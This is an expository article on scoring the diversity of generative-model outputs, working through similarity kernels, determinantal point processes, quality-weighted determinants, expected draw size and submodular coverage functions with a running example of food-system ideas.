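# Measuring the diversity of a generated set with determinantal point processes and submodular functions

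## Sets, similarity and what "diverse" can mean

A generative model learns from a collection of examples, such as texts, images or engineering designs, and produces new items of the same kind. A diversity measure gives a set of these items a number for how much they differ from one another. Much of the vocabulary comes from ecologists and economists, who first worked on the problem with species and market shares. Determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions over sets and come from quantum physics, score a set by the volume its items span in a space where similar items lie close together. Submodular functions score how much of a list of topics, clusters or reference items the set covers, and a second item on a topic adds less to the score than the first.

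The online design community OpenIDEO asked its members how to better connect food production and consumption, and received 606 ideas. *Ranking ideas for diversity and quality* (Ahmed and Fuge, 2017) uses four of them as an example, each scored by human raters. *Compost It!* (20 points) proposes a closed-loop composting system in partnership with the city. The second idea (12 points) is a state-wide scheme in which residents separate their compost material and leave it at the kerb for pickup. The other two are a festival of local food and art with edible sculptures (9 points) and a non-profit that grows vegetables and delivers them to an online community of customers (3 points). A designer who has time for two ideas and picks the highest-rated gets both composting schemes.

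Even if the raters judged every idea correctly, the pair is a poor choice for someone looking for inspiration. The raters looked at one idea at a time, so kerbside pickup has 12 points whether it is paired with *Compost It!* or with the festival. Adding up or averaging the points does not help, because replacing every member of a set with a copy of the best idea never lowers the total or the average. The best possible set by that standard is *Compost It!* repeated. The redundancy is in the relation between the two ideas, and a measure can capture it only if it takes both of them as input. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, makes the same point about policy. He argues that diversity is a property of a whole system, though advocates of a particular energy source or technology often talk as if a single element could have it.

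Mode collapse is a generative model's failure to produce some of the kinds of item found in its training data. Researchers first described it in generative adversarial networks, where one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones, and sometimes produces only a few kinds of image that pass this test. Language models do something similar. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models with plain requests such as "Write a story". They found that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of eleven words, among them the names Elias and Mara and the professions keeper and clockmaker, and about half had a lighthouse in them. A reader could not detect this repetition from a single story, and the training data does not account for it. For the one model whose data is public, only 3.8% of the stories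 used in the later stages of training contained any of the eleven words, and the rest ranged over fan fiction, video games and cartoons.

Correctness, like literary quality, is a poor guide to diversity. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) asked the model GPT-5.6 Sol for eight answers to each of 128 graph-colouring problems that have several valid solutions. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight answers to a problem contained on average only 1.16 different colourings. The likely cause is training that gives every correct answer the same reward, so the answer a model already gives most often gets the most reinforcement. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore measure the chance that two correct answers to the same problem differ, separately from accuracy. On the three easier levels of their benchmark, the leading models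 were right 99.1% of the time, and the chance that two of their correct answers differed was 0.232. For the most diverse of the very small models, that chance was 0.570, and the model was right about a quarter of the time.

A program can decide whether two colourings are the same, so it is possible to count the distinct ones. No such program exists for stories or ideas about food. Two stories or ideas may be near-copies, loosely alike or unrelated, so a measure of diversity has to start from a number for how similar each pair is.

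### Similarity as a table of numbers

The usual way to get that number is through an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an item, with similar items getting similar lists. One can think of the list as the coordinates of a point, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Ahmed and Fuge use a simple kind called TF-IDF, which has one entry per word. The entry is large when the word is frequent in the text and rare in the other texts. Neural networks now produce most embeddings. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that an embedding may follow a text's meaning or its style. The choice of embedding therefore determines which differences a score can detect.

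To compare two embeddings, we scale each to length 1, multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. The sum is their inner product. Because both have length 1, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The four ideas have the following similarity matrix.

| | Compost It! | Kerbside pickup | Food festival | Online farming |
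|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compost It!** | 1 | 0.61 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| **Kerbside pickup** | 0.61 | 1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| **Food festival** | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 1 | under 0.1 |
| **Online farming** | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 1 |

A good deal of what follows rests on two quantities that one can compute from such a matrix, its eigenvalues and its determinant. They are easiest to see with two items. Suppose their similarity is 0.8, so that the matrix is

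$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying a pair of numbers by this matrix usually changes their proportion, but certain pairs only grow or shrink. Here (1, 1) becomes (1.8, 1.8), and (1, −1) becomes (0.2, −0.2). The factors 1.8 and 0.2 are the eigenvalues of the matrix, and their product, 0.36, is its determinant. In general, two items with similarity *s* have eigenvalues 1 + *s* and 1 − *s*, and the determinant is 1 − *s*². Two copies of one item give eigenvalues 2 and 0 and a determinant of 0, while two unrelated items give eigenvalues 1 and 1 and a determinant of 1. As long as every item has similarity 1 with itself, the eigenvalues add up to the number of items, so redundancy makes them less equal without changing their total. Geometrically, the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram whose sides are the two arrows, and here that area is 0.6. The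 determinant is about 0.63 for the compost pair and at least 0.99 for any other two of the four ideas.

Some tables of pairwise similarities can't be cosines between vectors. Suppose a person rates the similarity of A and B as 0.9, B and C as 0.9, and A and C as 0. A cosine of 0.9 means an angle of about 26 degrees, so A and C can be at most about 52 degrees apart, and their similarity must be at least 0.62. Every matrix of inner products is positive semidefinite, meaning that it is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, but the matrix of these ratings has an eigenvalue of about −0.27.

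A similarity kernel gives the similarity of any two items. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) follows the standard definition, in which a function is a kernel only if the matrix of similarities among any finite set of items is positive semidefinite. A classical theorem then guarantees an embedding of the items, perhaps with infinitely many entries, whose inner products equal the kernel's values. Cosine similarity and the RBF kernel, exp(−*d*²/2σ²), both qualify. The RBF kernel falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance *d* between two embeddings grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. Similarities that people assign by hand may not qualify. Ahmed and Fuge's method allows such ratings but requires their matrix to be positive semidefinite.

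### Variety, balance and disparity

Once the similarities between items are known, one still has to decide what makes a set diverse. Stirling compared how ecology, economics, energy policy and other fields use the word and found that its meanings were combinations of three properties. Variety is the number of kinds of thing in a set, balance is how evenly the items are spread over those kinds, and disparity is how different the kinds are. Each raises diversity if the other two stay fixed. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with species. A community of 20 species has more variety than one of 10. Three species with 100 specimens each are better balanced than three with 150, 100 and 50. Five bird species and five insect species are more disparate than ten insect species.

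In practice the other two rarely stay fixed. Imagine two sets of six ideas for the food challenge. The compost set has six composting schemes, each of a different type, such as kerbside pickup, school gardens and worm farms. The mixed set has four kerbside pickup schemes, a festival and an online farm. If each type of scheme counts as a kind, the compost set has more variety, with six kinds against three, and more balance, because its items are spread evenly while four of the mixed set's six are of one kind. But suppose that two pickup schemes have a similarity of 0.9, two different types of composting 0.6, and ideas from different fields 0. The average similarity over all pairs is then 0.6 in the compost set and 0.36 in the mixed set, so the mixed set is more diverse by a measure based on differences between items.

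Variety also depends on how items are grouped. Someone who files all composting under one heading will count one kind in the compost set and three in the mixed set. Stirling argues that variety and balance always presuppose a judgement about disparity, because the boundaries between kinds depend on that judgement. One of his examples is "renewable energy", which may be a single entry in a list of fuels or may be split into wind, solar, hydro, tidal and biomass. Disparity alone is not enough to determine diversity either. An energy supply that draws 90% from one of three very different sources may reasonably count as less diverse than an equal mix of three more similar sources.

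A similarity matrix removes the need to sort items into categories, but it can miss differences in diversity, as van Dam (2019) shows in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*. The example uses two sets of three words, each with three letters. In the first set, all three words share the same letter, and in the second, each pair of words shares a different letter. Any two words in either set have one letter in common out of the five they use between them, so the similarity matrices are identical. But the first set uses seven letters in all and the second only six. Van Dam would call the first more diverse, but any score computed only from pairwise similarities, including the determinant and the average distance, must be the same for both. This objection matters most when the underlying features are known and countable, as with letters or the occupations an industry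 employs. It is harder to act on when the items are stories.

Engineers who evaluate generated designs use two other terms, uniformity and spread, which don't require sorting the designs into kinds. *Beyond Statistical Similarity* (Regenwetter, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) compares the space of designs to a balloon with small balls inside. Spread is the diameter of the balloon, and uniformity is high if the balls sit evenly throughout it and low if most of them crowd into a corner. Four designs at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line are uniform, since each is at distance 1 from its nearest neighbour, but their range is only 3. Four designs at 0, 0.1, 9.9 and 10 have a range of 10 but are less uniform, because they form two pairs of near-copies.

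Which of two real models has the more diverse output can also depend on whether one measures uniformity or spread. Regenwetter and colleagues trained two older types of generative model, a variational autoencoder and a generative adversarial network, on points in a plane that form six separate clusters. The average distance from a generated point to its nearest neighbour was 0.030 for the autoencoder and 0.019 for the adversarial network, so the autoencoder's output was more uniform. The smallest convex region containing all the points had an area of 5.651 for the autoencoder and 7.173 for the adversarial network, so the adversarial network's output was more spread out.

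Published papers often don't state that choice. Estève and colleagues found about 80 measures under more than 100 names in 188 papers on language processing, and few of the papers justified their choice. Counting kinds and averaging distances were the most common methods, and measures of balance alone were almost absent. Su and colleagues found the same name used for different calculations, such as the sum of pairwise distances in one paper and their mean in another.

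### Scores with and without reference data

All the scores so far are computed from the generated set alone. Others also use a reference set, which is a collection, often of real data, that the generated items are expected to cover. For example, Recall and Coverage, two common scores for image generators, estimate how much of the real data the generated images cover.

A reference-free score takes little compute and applies anywhere, but it rises with any kind of difference. Four strings of random characters would score higher than the four food ideas because they have nothing in common. Similarly, in the experiment with the six clusters, Regenwetter and colleagues attributed the autoencoder's lead in nearest-neighbour distance partly to points that it placed outside the data altogether. A raw score also doesn't show how much diversity there should be. To provide a point of comparison, Farnia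 and colleagues computed the Vendi Score, which can be read as an effective number of distinct items, for both real test images and generated ones. The generated images scored lower on every dataset they tried.

Reference data supplies the missing standard but has its own limits. A set gets no credit for good items of a kind the reference lacks, which matters in design, where new kinds are often the goal. The reference must also contain every kind of difference one cares about. Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) object in *DIMCIM* that this means gathering new images for every new category of interest. They instead have a language model list the attributes a thing can have, such as the colours of a refrigerator, and check how evenly a generator's images spread over the list. One image generator made refrigerators in few colours when the prompt named none, but could produce other colours on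 request. This method needs no reference images, but the list still fixes in advance which differences count, much as a reference set would.

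## Determinantal point processes and the determinant score

The determinant score takes only a similarity matrix as input and needs no reference set. It comes from a probability model that physicists first developed for electrons.

In 1958 Robert Hanbury Brown and Richard Twiss found that a detector lit by a hot source clicks in groups, as if the photons arrived in bunches. Bardenet, Feller and colleagues (2022), in *From point processes to quantum optics and back*, describe how Odile Macchi, then a doctoral student in Orsay, looked for a mathematical object to fit the click times. Her 1972 thesis treated them as a point process, a random configuration of points, here on a time axis. With Christine Bénard, a fellow student in physics, she then derived the process for electrons, whose clicks come at very regular intervals. Electrons are fermions, and by the Pauli exclusion principle two fermions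 cannot occupy the same quantum state. Macchi (1975), in *The coincidence approach to stochastic point processes*, called this the "fermion" process and recommended it "whenever the points are repulsive". Borodin (2009), in *Determinantal point processes*, traces the later name, "determinantal", to work on a system with two kinds of particle, in which particles of the same kind repelled each other and particles of different kinds attracted.

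The determinant enters through the chance of finding points at given places. A function *C*(*x*, *y*) describes the process, and the probability density of finding one point at *x* and another at *y* is

$$C(x,x)\,C(y,y)-C(x,y)\,C(y,x),$$

the determinant of a two-by-two table. Independent points would have only the first product. If *C* is real and symmetric, the second product is a square, so it can only lower the density. As *y* approaches *x* the two products become equal, and the density falls to zero. (Without symmetry the second product can be negative, which is how a determinant can also describe attraction.) Tran, Petrovic and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Dependence as a toolbox for machine learning*, work out how strong the repulsion is at short range. For independent points on a line, the chance that a short interval contains two or more is proportional to the square of its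 length. For a determinantal process with a smooth symmetric function it shrinks at least as fast as the cube. Plotted on a square, independent points form clumps and leave gaps, while points from a determinantal process look almost like a slightly shaken grid.

Mathematicians had used such processes to study random matrices since the early 1960s, as Borodin notes, before Macchi identified them as a distinct class. Computer scientists took them up in the 2010s. Tran and colleagues cite Alex Kulesza and Ben Taskar's 2012 survey, *Determinantal point processes for machine learning*, for the early work in that field. In machine learning, the points are usually items in a finite list, such as the sentences of a news article, and the task might be to pick a few sentences that summarise the article without repeating one another.

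### The L-ensemble

Machine learning mostly uses a form of determinantal point process, or DPP, called the L-ensemble. It starts from a ground set of *N* items, which is the full pool available, and a symmetric positive semidefinite matrix *L* with a row and a column for each item. For the moment *L* is just the similarity matrix. The process draws a random subset of the pool, and the probability that it draws exactly the subset *S* is

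$$P(S)=\frac{\det(L_S)}{\det(L+I)}.$$

The matrix *L<sub>S</sub>* contains only the rows and columns of *L* for items in *S*. *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. By convention, the determinant of *L<sub>S</sub>* is 1 when *S* is empty.

Three of the four food ideas are enough to illustrate the formula: *Compost It!*, kerbside pickup and the food festival. The two composting schemes have a similarity of 0.61, and the festival's similarity to either is small enough to treat as 0.

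| Subset | det(*L<sub>S</sub>*) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.138 |
| Any single idea | 1 each | 0.138 each |
| *Compost It!* and festival | 1 | 0.138 |
| Kerbside pickup and festival | 1 | 0.138 |
| *Compost It!* and kerbside pickup | 0.63 | 0.087 |
| All three | 0.63 | 0.087 |

The determinants of the eight subsets add up to 7.26, and dividing by that total turns them into probabilities. The denominator det(*L* + *I*) always equals this total. A determinant is linear in each column, and each column of *L* + *I* is a column of *L* plus a column of *I*. Splitting every column gives 2<sup>*N*</sup> determinants, one for each way of choosing between the two parts. Choosing the column of *I* for an item is equivalent to deleting the item's row and column, so each choice leaves det(*L<sub>S</sub>*) for a different subset *S*. The 606 ideas of the food challenge have more than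 10<sup>182</sup> subsets, but computing the denominator takes only one determinant of a 606 by 606 matrix.

*L* has to be positive semidefinite because otherwise the formula can give a set a negative probability. For example, if A and C each have a similarity of 0.9 with B and 0 with each other, which is impossible for cosines, the determinant is −0.62.

In the example, each composting scheme appears in 44.9% of draws. The two appear together in 17.3% of draws, compared with 20.1% if they were independent. The gap is much wider for two items with a similarity of 0.9, which appear together in 6.0% of draws, compared with 13.9% under independence. Two unrelated items appear independently, each in half of all draws and both in a quarter. These inclusion probabilities come from the matrix *M* = *L*(*L* + *I*)<sup>−1</sup>, which corresponds to Macchi's function *C*. The probability that items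 *i* and *j* are both in the draw is *M<sub>ii</sub>M<sub>jj</sub>* − *M<sub>ij</sub>*². If *L* has an eigenvalue λ, then *M* has the eigenvalue λ/(1 + λ).

### Why the determinant is a squared volume

The determinant of two items, 1 − *s*², is the squared area of a parallelogram. For three items, it is the squared volume of a slanted box. If the embeddings are the columns of a matrix *B*, the similarity matrix is *B*<sup>T</sup>*B*, since each of its entries is the inner product of two columns. When *B* is square, the volume of the box is the absolute value of det(*B*), and det(*B*<sup>T</sup>*B*) = det(*B*)². The same holds when the embeddings have more dimensions than there are items, because *n* embeddings can always be rotated into an *n*-dimensional space without changing their inner products.

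We can also compute the volume one item at a time. The first arrow has length 1. The second multiplies the volume by its height above the line through the first, and the third multiplies it by its height above the plane through the first two. An item similar to those already included has a small height, so it shrinks the product.

For three items whose pairwise similarities are *a*, *b* and *c*, the determinant works out to

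$$1+2abc-a^2-b^2-c^2.$$

A set whose three similarities are all 0.3 has the same average similarity as one whose similarities are 0.9, 0 and 0, but the determinant is 0.784 for the first set and 0.19 for the second. In the first set, the second item has a squared height of 0.91 and the third 0.86. In the second set, one item is unrelated to the others and has a height of 1, but the near-copy has a squared height of only 0.19. Most of the difference comes from the squared terms in the formula, which subtract 0.27 in total for three similarities of 0.3 and 0.81 for a single similarity of 0.9.

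For a user who worries about near-copies, the determinant is the better score here. But it can also rise when two members of a set become more alike, which fits less well with everyday ideas of diversity and never happens with an average of pairwise distances. Suppose A and C each have a similarity of 0.5 with B. If A and C are unrelated, the determinant is 0.5. If their similarity rises to 0.25, the determinant rises to 0.5625, and it falls back to 0.5 when their similarity reaches 0.5. This happens because A and C both share something with B. Once that shared part is removed, the arrows left for A and C are at right angles exactly when the similarity between A and C is 0.25. Below that value, the remaining arrows point in partly opposite directions, which reduces the volume just as much as pointing in partly the same direction.

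An extreme case is three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. No two are alike, but together they span no volume, so the determinant is 0. This problem matters little for a handful of items whose embeddings have hundreds of entries. The RBF kernel avoids it because its values are inner products in an infinite-dimensional space, where distinct items always span some volume.

### Quality and similarity in one matrix

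A summary made of unrelated sentences is useless if none of them is important. DPPs handle this by giving each item a quality *q<sub>i</sub>*, a positive number, and setting *L<sub>ij</sub>* = *q<sub>i</sub>K<sub>ij</sub>q<sub>j</sub>*, where *K* is the similarity matrix. In the geometric picture the arrow's direction stands for what the item is like and its length for how good it is. Quality then separates from similarity in the determinant:

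$$\det(L_S)=\Big(\prod_{i\in S}q_i^2\Big)\det(K_S).$$

The first factor grows with the quality of the items in the set, and the second with their diversity. The second factor can be computed from any similarity kernel.

With the raters' points for the food ideas as qualities, the two composting schemes score (20 × 12)² × 0.63, or about 36,200, while *Compost It!* with the festival scores (20 × 9)², or 32,400. The redundant pair still scores higher because its advantage in points outweighs its loss of volume. Someone who disagrees with this balance between quality and diversity needs a way to change it.

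Multiplying all the points by a constant does not help, as Chen and Ahmed (2020), in *PaDGAN*, point out. It makes every arrow longer by the same factor, so the volumes of all pairs grow in proportion. PaDGAN is a generative adversarial network for engineering designs, such as the cross-sections of aircraft wings, where quality might be the ratio of lift to drag. Its training adds a penalty to the usual objective, equal to minus the logarithm of det(*L*) for a batch of generated designs, divided by the size of the batch. Chen and Ahmed raise every quality to a power γ₀ before putting it into *L*. The logarithm shows what the exponent does:

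$$\log\det(L_S)=2\gamma_0\sum_{i\in S}\log q_i+\log\det(K_S).$$

The exponent γ₀ weights the quality term, whereas multiplying every quality by a constant only adds the same amount to the logarithm for every set of a given size. At γ₀ = 0, all qualities become 1 and only diversity counts. At very large values, the best items dominate, however similar they are. For the food ideas, the switch from favoring diversity to favoring quality happens at an exponent of about 0.8.

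| Exponent γ₀ | Determinant of the composting pair, relative to *Compost It!* with the festival |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.98 |

In their experiments, Chen and Ahmed used quality scores between 0 and 1 and chose an exponent of 2 after a few initial trials. The right value depends on the problem and on how the quality scores are distributed.

Their argument against the constant factor holds only for sets of equal size. Each additional item contributes another factor of the constant squared to the determinant, so larger qualities shift a DPP towards larger sets. Yuan and Kitani (2019) use this in *Diverse Trajectory Forecasting with Determinantal Point Processes*. Their system predicts several possible future paths for a car or a pedestrian, and a larger base quality at test time encourages the DPP to keep more of them.

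The same system shows that a poorly chosen quality can cancel the effect of the similarity term. If the quality of a predicted path were its probability, and cars at a junction went straight eight times out of ten, the set would favour straight paths and the turns would disappear. Yuan and Kitani instead give full quality to every path whose latent code, the list of numbers from which the model generates it, lies within a radius that contains 90% of the model's ordinary samples. Quality falls steeply outside that radius. A rare turn therefore counts as much as the usual route, while an absurd path counts for almost nothing. A smaller radius makes the set more probable and less diverse.

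In *Flexible Modeling of Diversity with Strongly Log-Concave Distributions*, Robinson, Sra and Jegelka (2019) consider the main drawback of DPPs and their relatives to be the difficulty of controlling how strongly they favour diversity. They keep the qualities fixed, raise the probability of each whole set to a power between 0 and 1, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the three food ideas have equal quality, the composting pair makes up 24% of draws of two at power 1, 28% at power 0.5, and a third at power 0, where every pair is equally likely. Above 1, a property needed for the method's sampling guarantees can fail, so in practice the power is only used to weaken the repulsion. It doesn't help with scoring, because raising every determinant to the same positive power never changes which of two sets has the larger determinant. An exponent on quality can change that order,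 as the food ideas show.

### From a probability to a score

A DPP assigns probabilities to the subsets of one fixed pool. For a summary, the pool is the article, and the denominator of these probabilities, det(*L* + *I*), can be computed. A generative model has no such pool. It could produce any story or any wing shape, so there is no finite matrix *L* and the denominator can't be computed. Chen and Ahmed drop it, arguing that it doesn't affect a search for the best subset of a fixed size. This is true within a single pool, since all subsets share the same denominator. Sets from two different generators have no common pool, so the determinant is then only a squared volume.

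One could instead treat each generated set as its own ground set and score it by the probability that the DPP draws all of it, det(*L*)/det(*L* + *I*). This is 0.17 for the compost pair and 0.25 for two unrelated ideas. But it halves with every unrelated item added, so ten completely different items get about 0.001. It also does not measure how likely the generator was to produce the set. Using det(*L*) alone removes the halving. As long as each item has similarity 1 with itself, det(*L*) lies between 0 and 1 and reaches 1 only if all the items are unrelated, however many there are.

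The remaining score is useful for ranking sets and little else. A determinant of 0.63 doesn't mean that anything happens 63% of the time. Ratios are also hard to interpret. The three items with similarities of 0.3 have about four times the squared volume of the set with the near-copy, but only twice the volume, and the logarithms of the two determinants, −0.24 and −1.66, differ by a factor of about seven. All three measures rank the two sets in the same order, and there is no mathematical reason to treat any one of them as the true size of the gap.

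The choice between the determinant and its logarithm starts to matter when one averages over many sets. Chen and Ahmed's diversity score takes 1,000 generated designs, draws 1,000 random subsets of ten from them, and averages the logarithms of the subsets' determinants. Suppose one generator's subsets all have a determinant of 0.5, while half of another's have 0.9 and half 0.2. The second generator has the higher average determinant, 0.55 against 0.5, but the first has the higher average logarithm, −0.69 against −0.86, because the logarithm falls steeply as the determinant approaches zero. The averaged logarithm therefore penalizes near-copies in a few subsets more than it rewards variety in the rest. PaDGAN trains on a matrix that includes quality, but this score leaves quality out. Chen and Ahmed report average quality separately, so a reader can see whether diversity or quality has changed.

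The volume also has no built-in target value. PaDGAN makes it as large as the rest of the training allows, whereas an earlier method, GDPP, by Elfeki and colleagues, aims to match the diversity of the training data. Chen and Ahmed object that if the data favours a few kinds of design, a model trained to match it will favour them too. That is a good reason to maximise the volume if the purpose is to find new designs, but a weaker one if the purpose is to reproduce a population faithfully, since the imbalance may be part of what the model should learn.

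### The expected size of a draw

Yuan and Kitani found a practical problem with using the volume. A car at a junction can go straight on, left or right, so if a system predicts ten paths, some of them will be alike. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and near-copies push at least one eigenvalue close to zero, which makes the whole product close to zero. Yuan and Kitani instead treat the ten paths as a ground set and calculate how many of them a DPP would draw on average. Since a DPP seldom draws similar items together, it draws more from a diverse set than from a repetitive one.

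This average has a short formula. As Tran and colleagues explain, the number of points that a DPP draws has the same distribution as the number of heads in a series of independent coin tosses, one for each eigenvalue of *M*, with that eigenvalue as the chance of heads. The eigenvalues of *M* are λ/(1 + λ), so the expected size is

$$\sum_{i}\frac{\lambda_i}{1+\lambda_i}.$$

The kernel matrix of two identical items has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so the expected number of items drawn is 2/3 + 0 = 2/3. For two unrelated items, the eigenvalues are 1 and 1, and the expected number is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The determinants of the subsets confirm the result for the identical pair. The empty set and each single item have determinant 1, and the pair has determinant 0, so the process draws one item with probability 2/3 and none with probability 1/3.

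| Set | Determinant | Its logarithm | Expected size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical items | 0 | −∞ | 0.67 |
| The compost pair (similarity 0.61) | 0.63 | −0.47 | 0.90 |
| Two unrelated items | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Three items, similarities 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.19 | −1.66 | 1.25 |
| Three items, similarities 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.784 | −0.24 | 1.44 |
| Three unrelated items | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

Each eigenvalue now adds a term to a sum, so an eigenvalue of zero adds nothing but leaves the other terms unchanged. A set of two copies and one unrelated item has an expected size of 1.17, against 0.75 for three copies of one item, while both sets have a determinant of 0. In general, *n* copies of one item score *n*/(*n* + 1) and *n* unrelated items score *n*/2. For ten items, the score ranges from 0.91 to 5.

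The expected size depends on the scale of the item qualities, a setting that the determinant of a fixed-size set does not need. With every quality set to 1, two unrelated items score 1 rather than 2, because the process draws each of them only half the time. If every quality is 3, the eigenvalues grow ninefold. The unrelated pair then scores 1.8 and the identical pair 0.95, close to the number of distinct items in each. With very small qualities, both pairs score nearly the same, so the score barely reflects similarity. Yuan and Kitani set the base quality to 1 during training. Expected sizes are comparable only if they are computed with the same setting.

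Yuan and Kitani compared the two scores as training objectives on 3.6 million frames of human motion, where the system was given half a second of movement and predicted the next two seconds. With ten predictions per case, the objectives did about equally well. The expected size gave somewhat more varied predictions, with an average distance of 0.381 between a prediction and its nearest neighbour, compared with 0.343 for the log-likelihood, the logarithm of det(*L*)/det(*L* + *I*). The error of the closest prediction was almost the same, at 0.340 and 0.335 respectively. With 50 predictions, the expected-size version trained normally, but the log-likelihood version became numerically unstable and failed to learn a model, even after they added a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix. This is good evidence that the expected size is easier to optimise when near-copies are unavoidable. The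 comparison does not test which score is the better measure for a finished set, where nothing has to be optimised and the log-determinant's sensitivity to near-copies may be desirable.

Changing the kernel had a far larger effect than changing the score. Yuan and Kitani also trained a version that used cosine similarity instead of an RBF kernel. Its ten predictions per case were about 13 times as far apart as with the RBF kernel, but the closest one was more than seven times as far from the true movement. A later system for predicting the paths of road users, in *Diverse Probabilistic Trajectory Forecasting with Admissibility Constraints* (2023), keeps the expected size as its measure of diversity. It controls quality with a separate training term that uses a map to keep the predicted paths within the drivable area.

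## Submodular functions and coverage scores

The determinant depends only on how the members of a set relate to one another. The food festival and the online farm have a determinant of about 1, the highest possible, but a designer who saw only those two would not learn that the other two ideas are about composting. A coverage score starts from a list of things that a set should include, such as topics or reference items, and measures how much of the list the set covers. The usual coverage scores and the logarithm of the determinant share a mathematical property called submodularity.

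### Counting concepts

Suppose someone tags the four food ideas with the concepts they involve.

| Idea | Concepts |
|---|---|
| *Compost It!* | composting, city partnership |
| Kerbside pickup | composting, collection from homes |
| Food festival | local food, art |
| Online farming | local food, online community |

The simplest coverage score is the number of different concepts in a set of ideas. The two composting schemes cover three concepts, while *Compost It!* and the festival cover four. The number of concepts an idea adds depends on which ideas are already in the set. Online farming adds two concepts to a set that contains only *Compost It!*, but one to a set that also contains the festival, because the festival already covers local food.

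A set function gives a number to every subset of the ground set. It is submodular if the gain from adding an item never grows as the set grows. Formally, for every set *A* inside a larger set *B*, and every item *x* outside *B*,

$$f(A+x)-f(A)\;\ge\;f(B+x)-f(B),$$

where *A* + *x* is the set *A* with *x* added. The concept count passes this test for any *A*, *B* and *x*. The gain from *x* is the number of its concepts that the set lacks, and *A* lacks every concept that *B* lacks. Bilmes (2022), in *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, proves that the condition is equivalent to a second one, *f*(*A*) + *f*(*B*) ≥ *f*(*A* ∪ *B*) + *f*(*A* ∩ *B*) for any two sets.

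The concept count is also monotone, meaning that it never falls when an item is added. Submodularity and monotonicity are separate properties, and even together they do not make a function a measure of diversity. The total of the raters' points has both properties but ignores redundancy. Kerbside pickup adds 12 points to any set, so the submodular inequality holds with equality. Bilmes argues for using submodular functions because an item should lose value once the set contains something similar and keep its value otherwise. A submodular function measures diversity only if its gains shrink for that reason.

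Some familiar diversity scores are not submodular. One is the smallest distance between any two members of a set, as Kaushal, Ramakrishnan and Iyer (2022) point out in *SUBMODLIB*, which describes a software library for submodular functions. Take two designs 10 apart, and a new design at distance 1 from the first. Adding it lowers the smallest distance from 10 to 1. But if the set already has another design at distance 1 from the second, adding the new one changes nothing. The gain therefore rises from −9 to 0 as the set grows, while submodularity requires that it never rise. The sum of all pairwise distances also has growing returns, since each new item adds its distance to every member already there.

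Concepts need not count equally. Weighted set cover gives each concept *u* a weight *w<sub>u</sub>* and adds up the weights of the concepts covered:

$$f(S)=\sum_u w_u\,\min(1,\,c_u(S)),$$

where *c<sub>u</sub>*(*S*) is the number of items in *S* that have concept *u*. With all weights at 1, the composting pair and the festival with the online farm both score 3. If composting has a weight of 3, the composting pair scores 5 and the other pair still scores 3. The more redundant pair now wins because it covers something that matters more, so the weights are a judgement about the subject as much as about diversity.

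Tags may also be uncertain, for instance when a program assigns them. Probabilistic coverage replaces the yes-or-no count with the probability that at least one item has the concept, treating the items as independent. If three ideas each have a 0.6 chance of involving local food, coverage of that concept is 0.6 with one idea, 0.84 with two and 0.936 with three, because each new idea closes 60% of the remaining gap to 1.

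### Why count attributes at all?

Economists have given the most developed argument that diversity should take this form. In *A Theory of Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe (2002) assign a value to each attribute a species can have and define a set's diversity as the total value of the attributes found in at least one member. This is weighted set cover, with attributes in place of concepts. Their later handbook chapter, *Diversity*, gives the example of whales, rhinoceroses and sharks. Whales and rhinos are both mammals, and whales and sharks both live in the ocean. Suppose each of these two shared attributes is worth 1, and each species' unique features are together worth 1. Whales alone are then worth 3, and all three species together are worth 5. Saving the whales adds 3 if nothing else survives, 2 if only the rhinos do, and 1 if both the rhinos and the sharks do.

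Nehring and Puppe justify this by asking how a person should rank lotteries over sets of species, since conservation policies only change the chances that species survive. Their axiom is that one policy is at least as good as another if it gives every attribute at least as high a chance of surviving. A person who accepts this axiom and ranks lotteries by their expected value must value a set by the sum of non-negative weights on its attributes.

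Under the axiom, a policy that saves exactly one of two species, chosen by a coin toss, is at least as good as a policy that saves both or neither on a coin toss. Each species has a one-half chance of survival under both policies, but any attribute the two share is certain to survive under the first and has only an even chance under the second. Someone who thinks the two species are worth more together than the sum of their separate values would disagree with this ranking. Bilmes gives everyday examples of such value, such as milk, which is worth more to someone who also has coffee. The same could be true of a set of design ideas if two of them only work in combination, and no attribute count can express that.

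The number of possible attributes is also a practical difficulty. With *n* items there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1, one for each group of items that might share something. That is 15 for the four food ideas, and each further idea roughly doubles the number. There are at most *n*(*n* − 1) pairwise dissimilarities, so it is useful to know when these and the values of single items are enough to determine the value of a set. Nehring and Puppe define the dissimilarity of *x* from *y* as what *x* adds to a set that contains only *y*. In the example, whales differ from rhinos by 2, but rhinos differ from whales by only 1, because whales have more attributes. Nehring and Puppe prove that, under a mild condition, the value of a set is determined by the values of single items and these dissimilarities, and rises with the dissimilarities, if and only if the attributes form no cycle. The shortest cycle has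 three items, and each pair shares something that the third lacks.

Van Dam's two sets of three-letter words differ in this way, because the set in which each pair of words shares a different letter forms a cycle. A set cover over letters gives that set a score of 6 and the other a score of 7.

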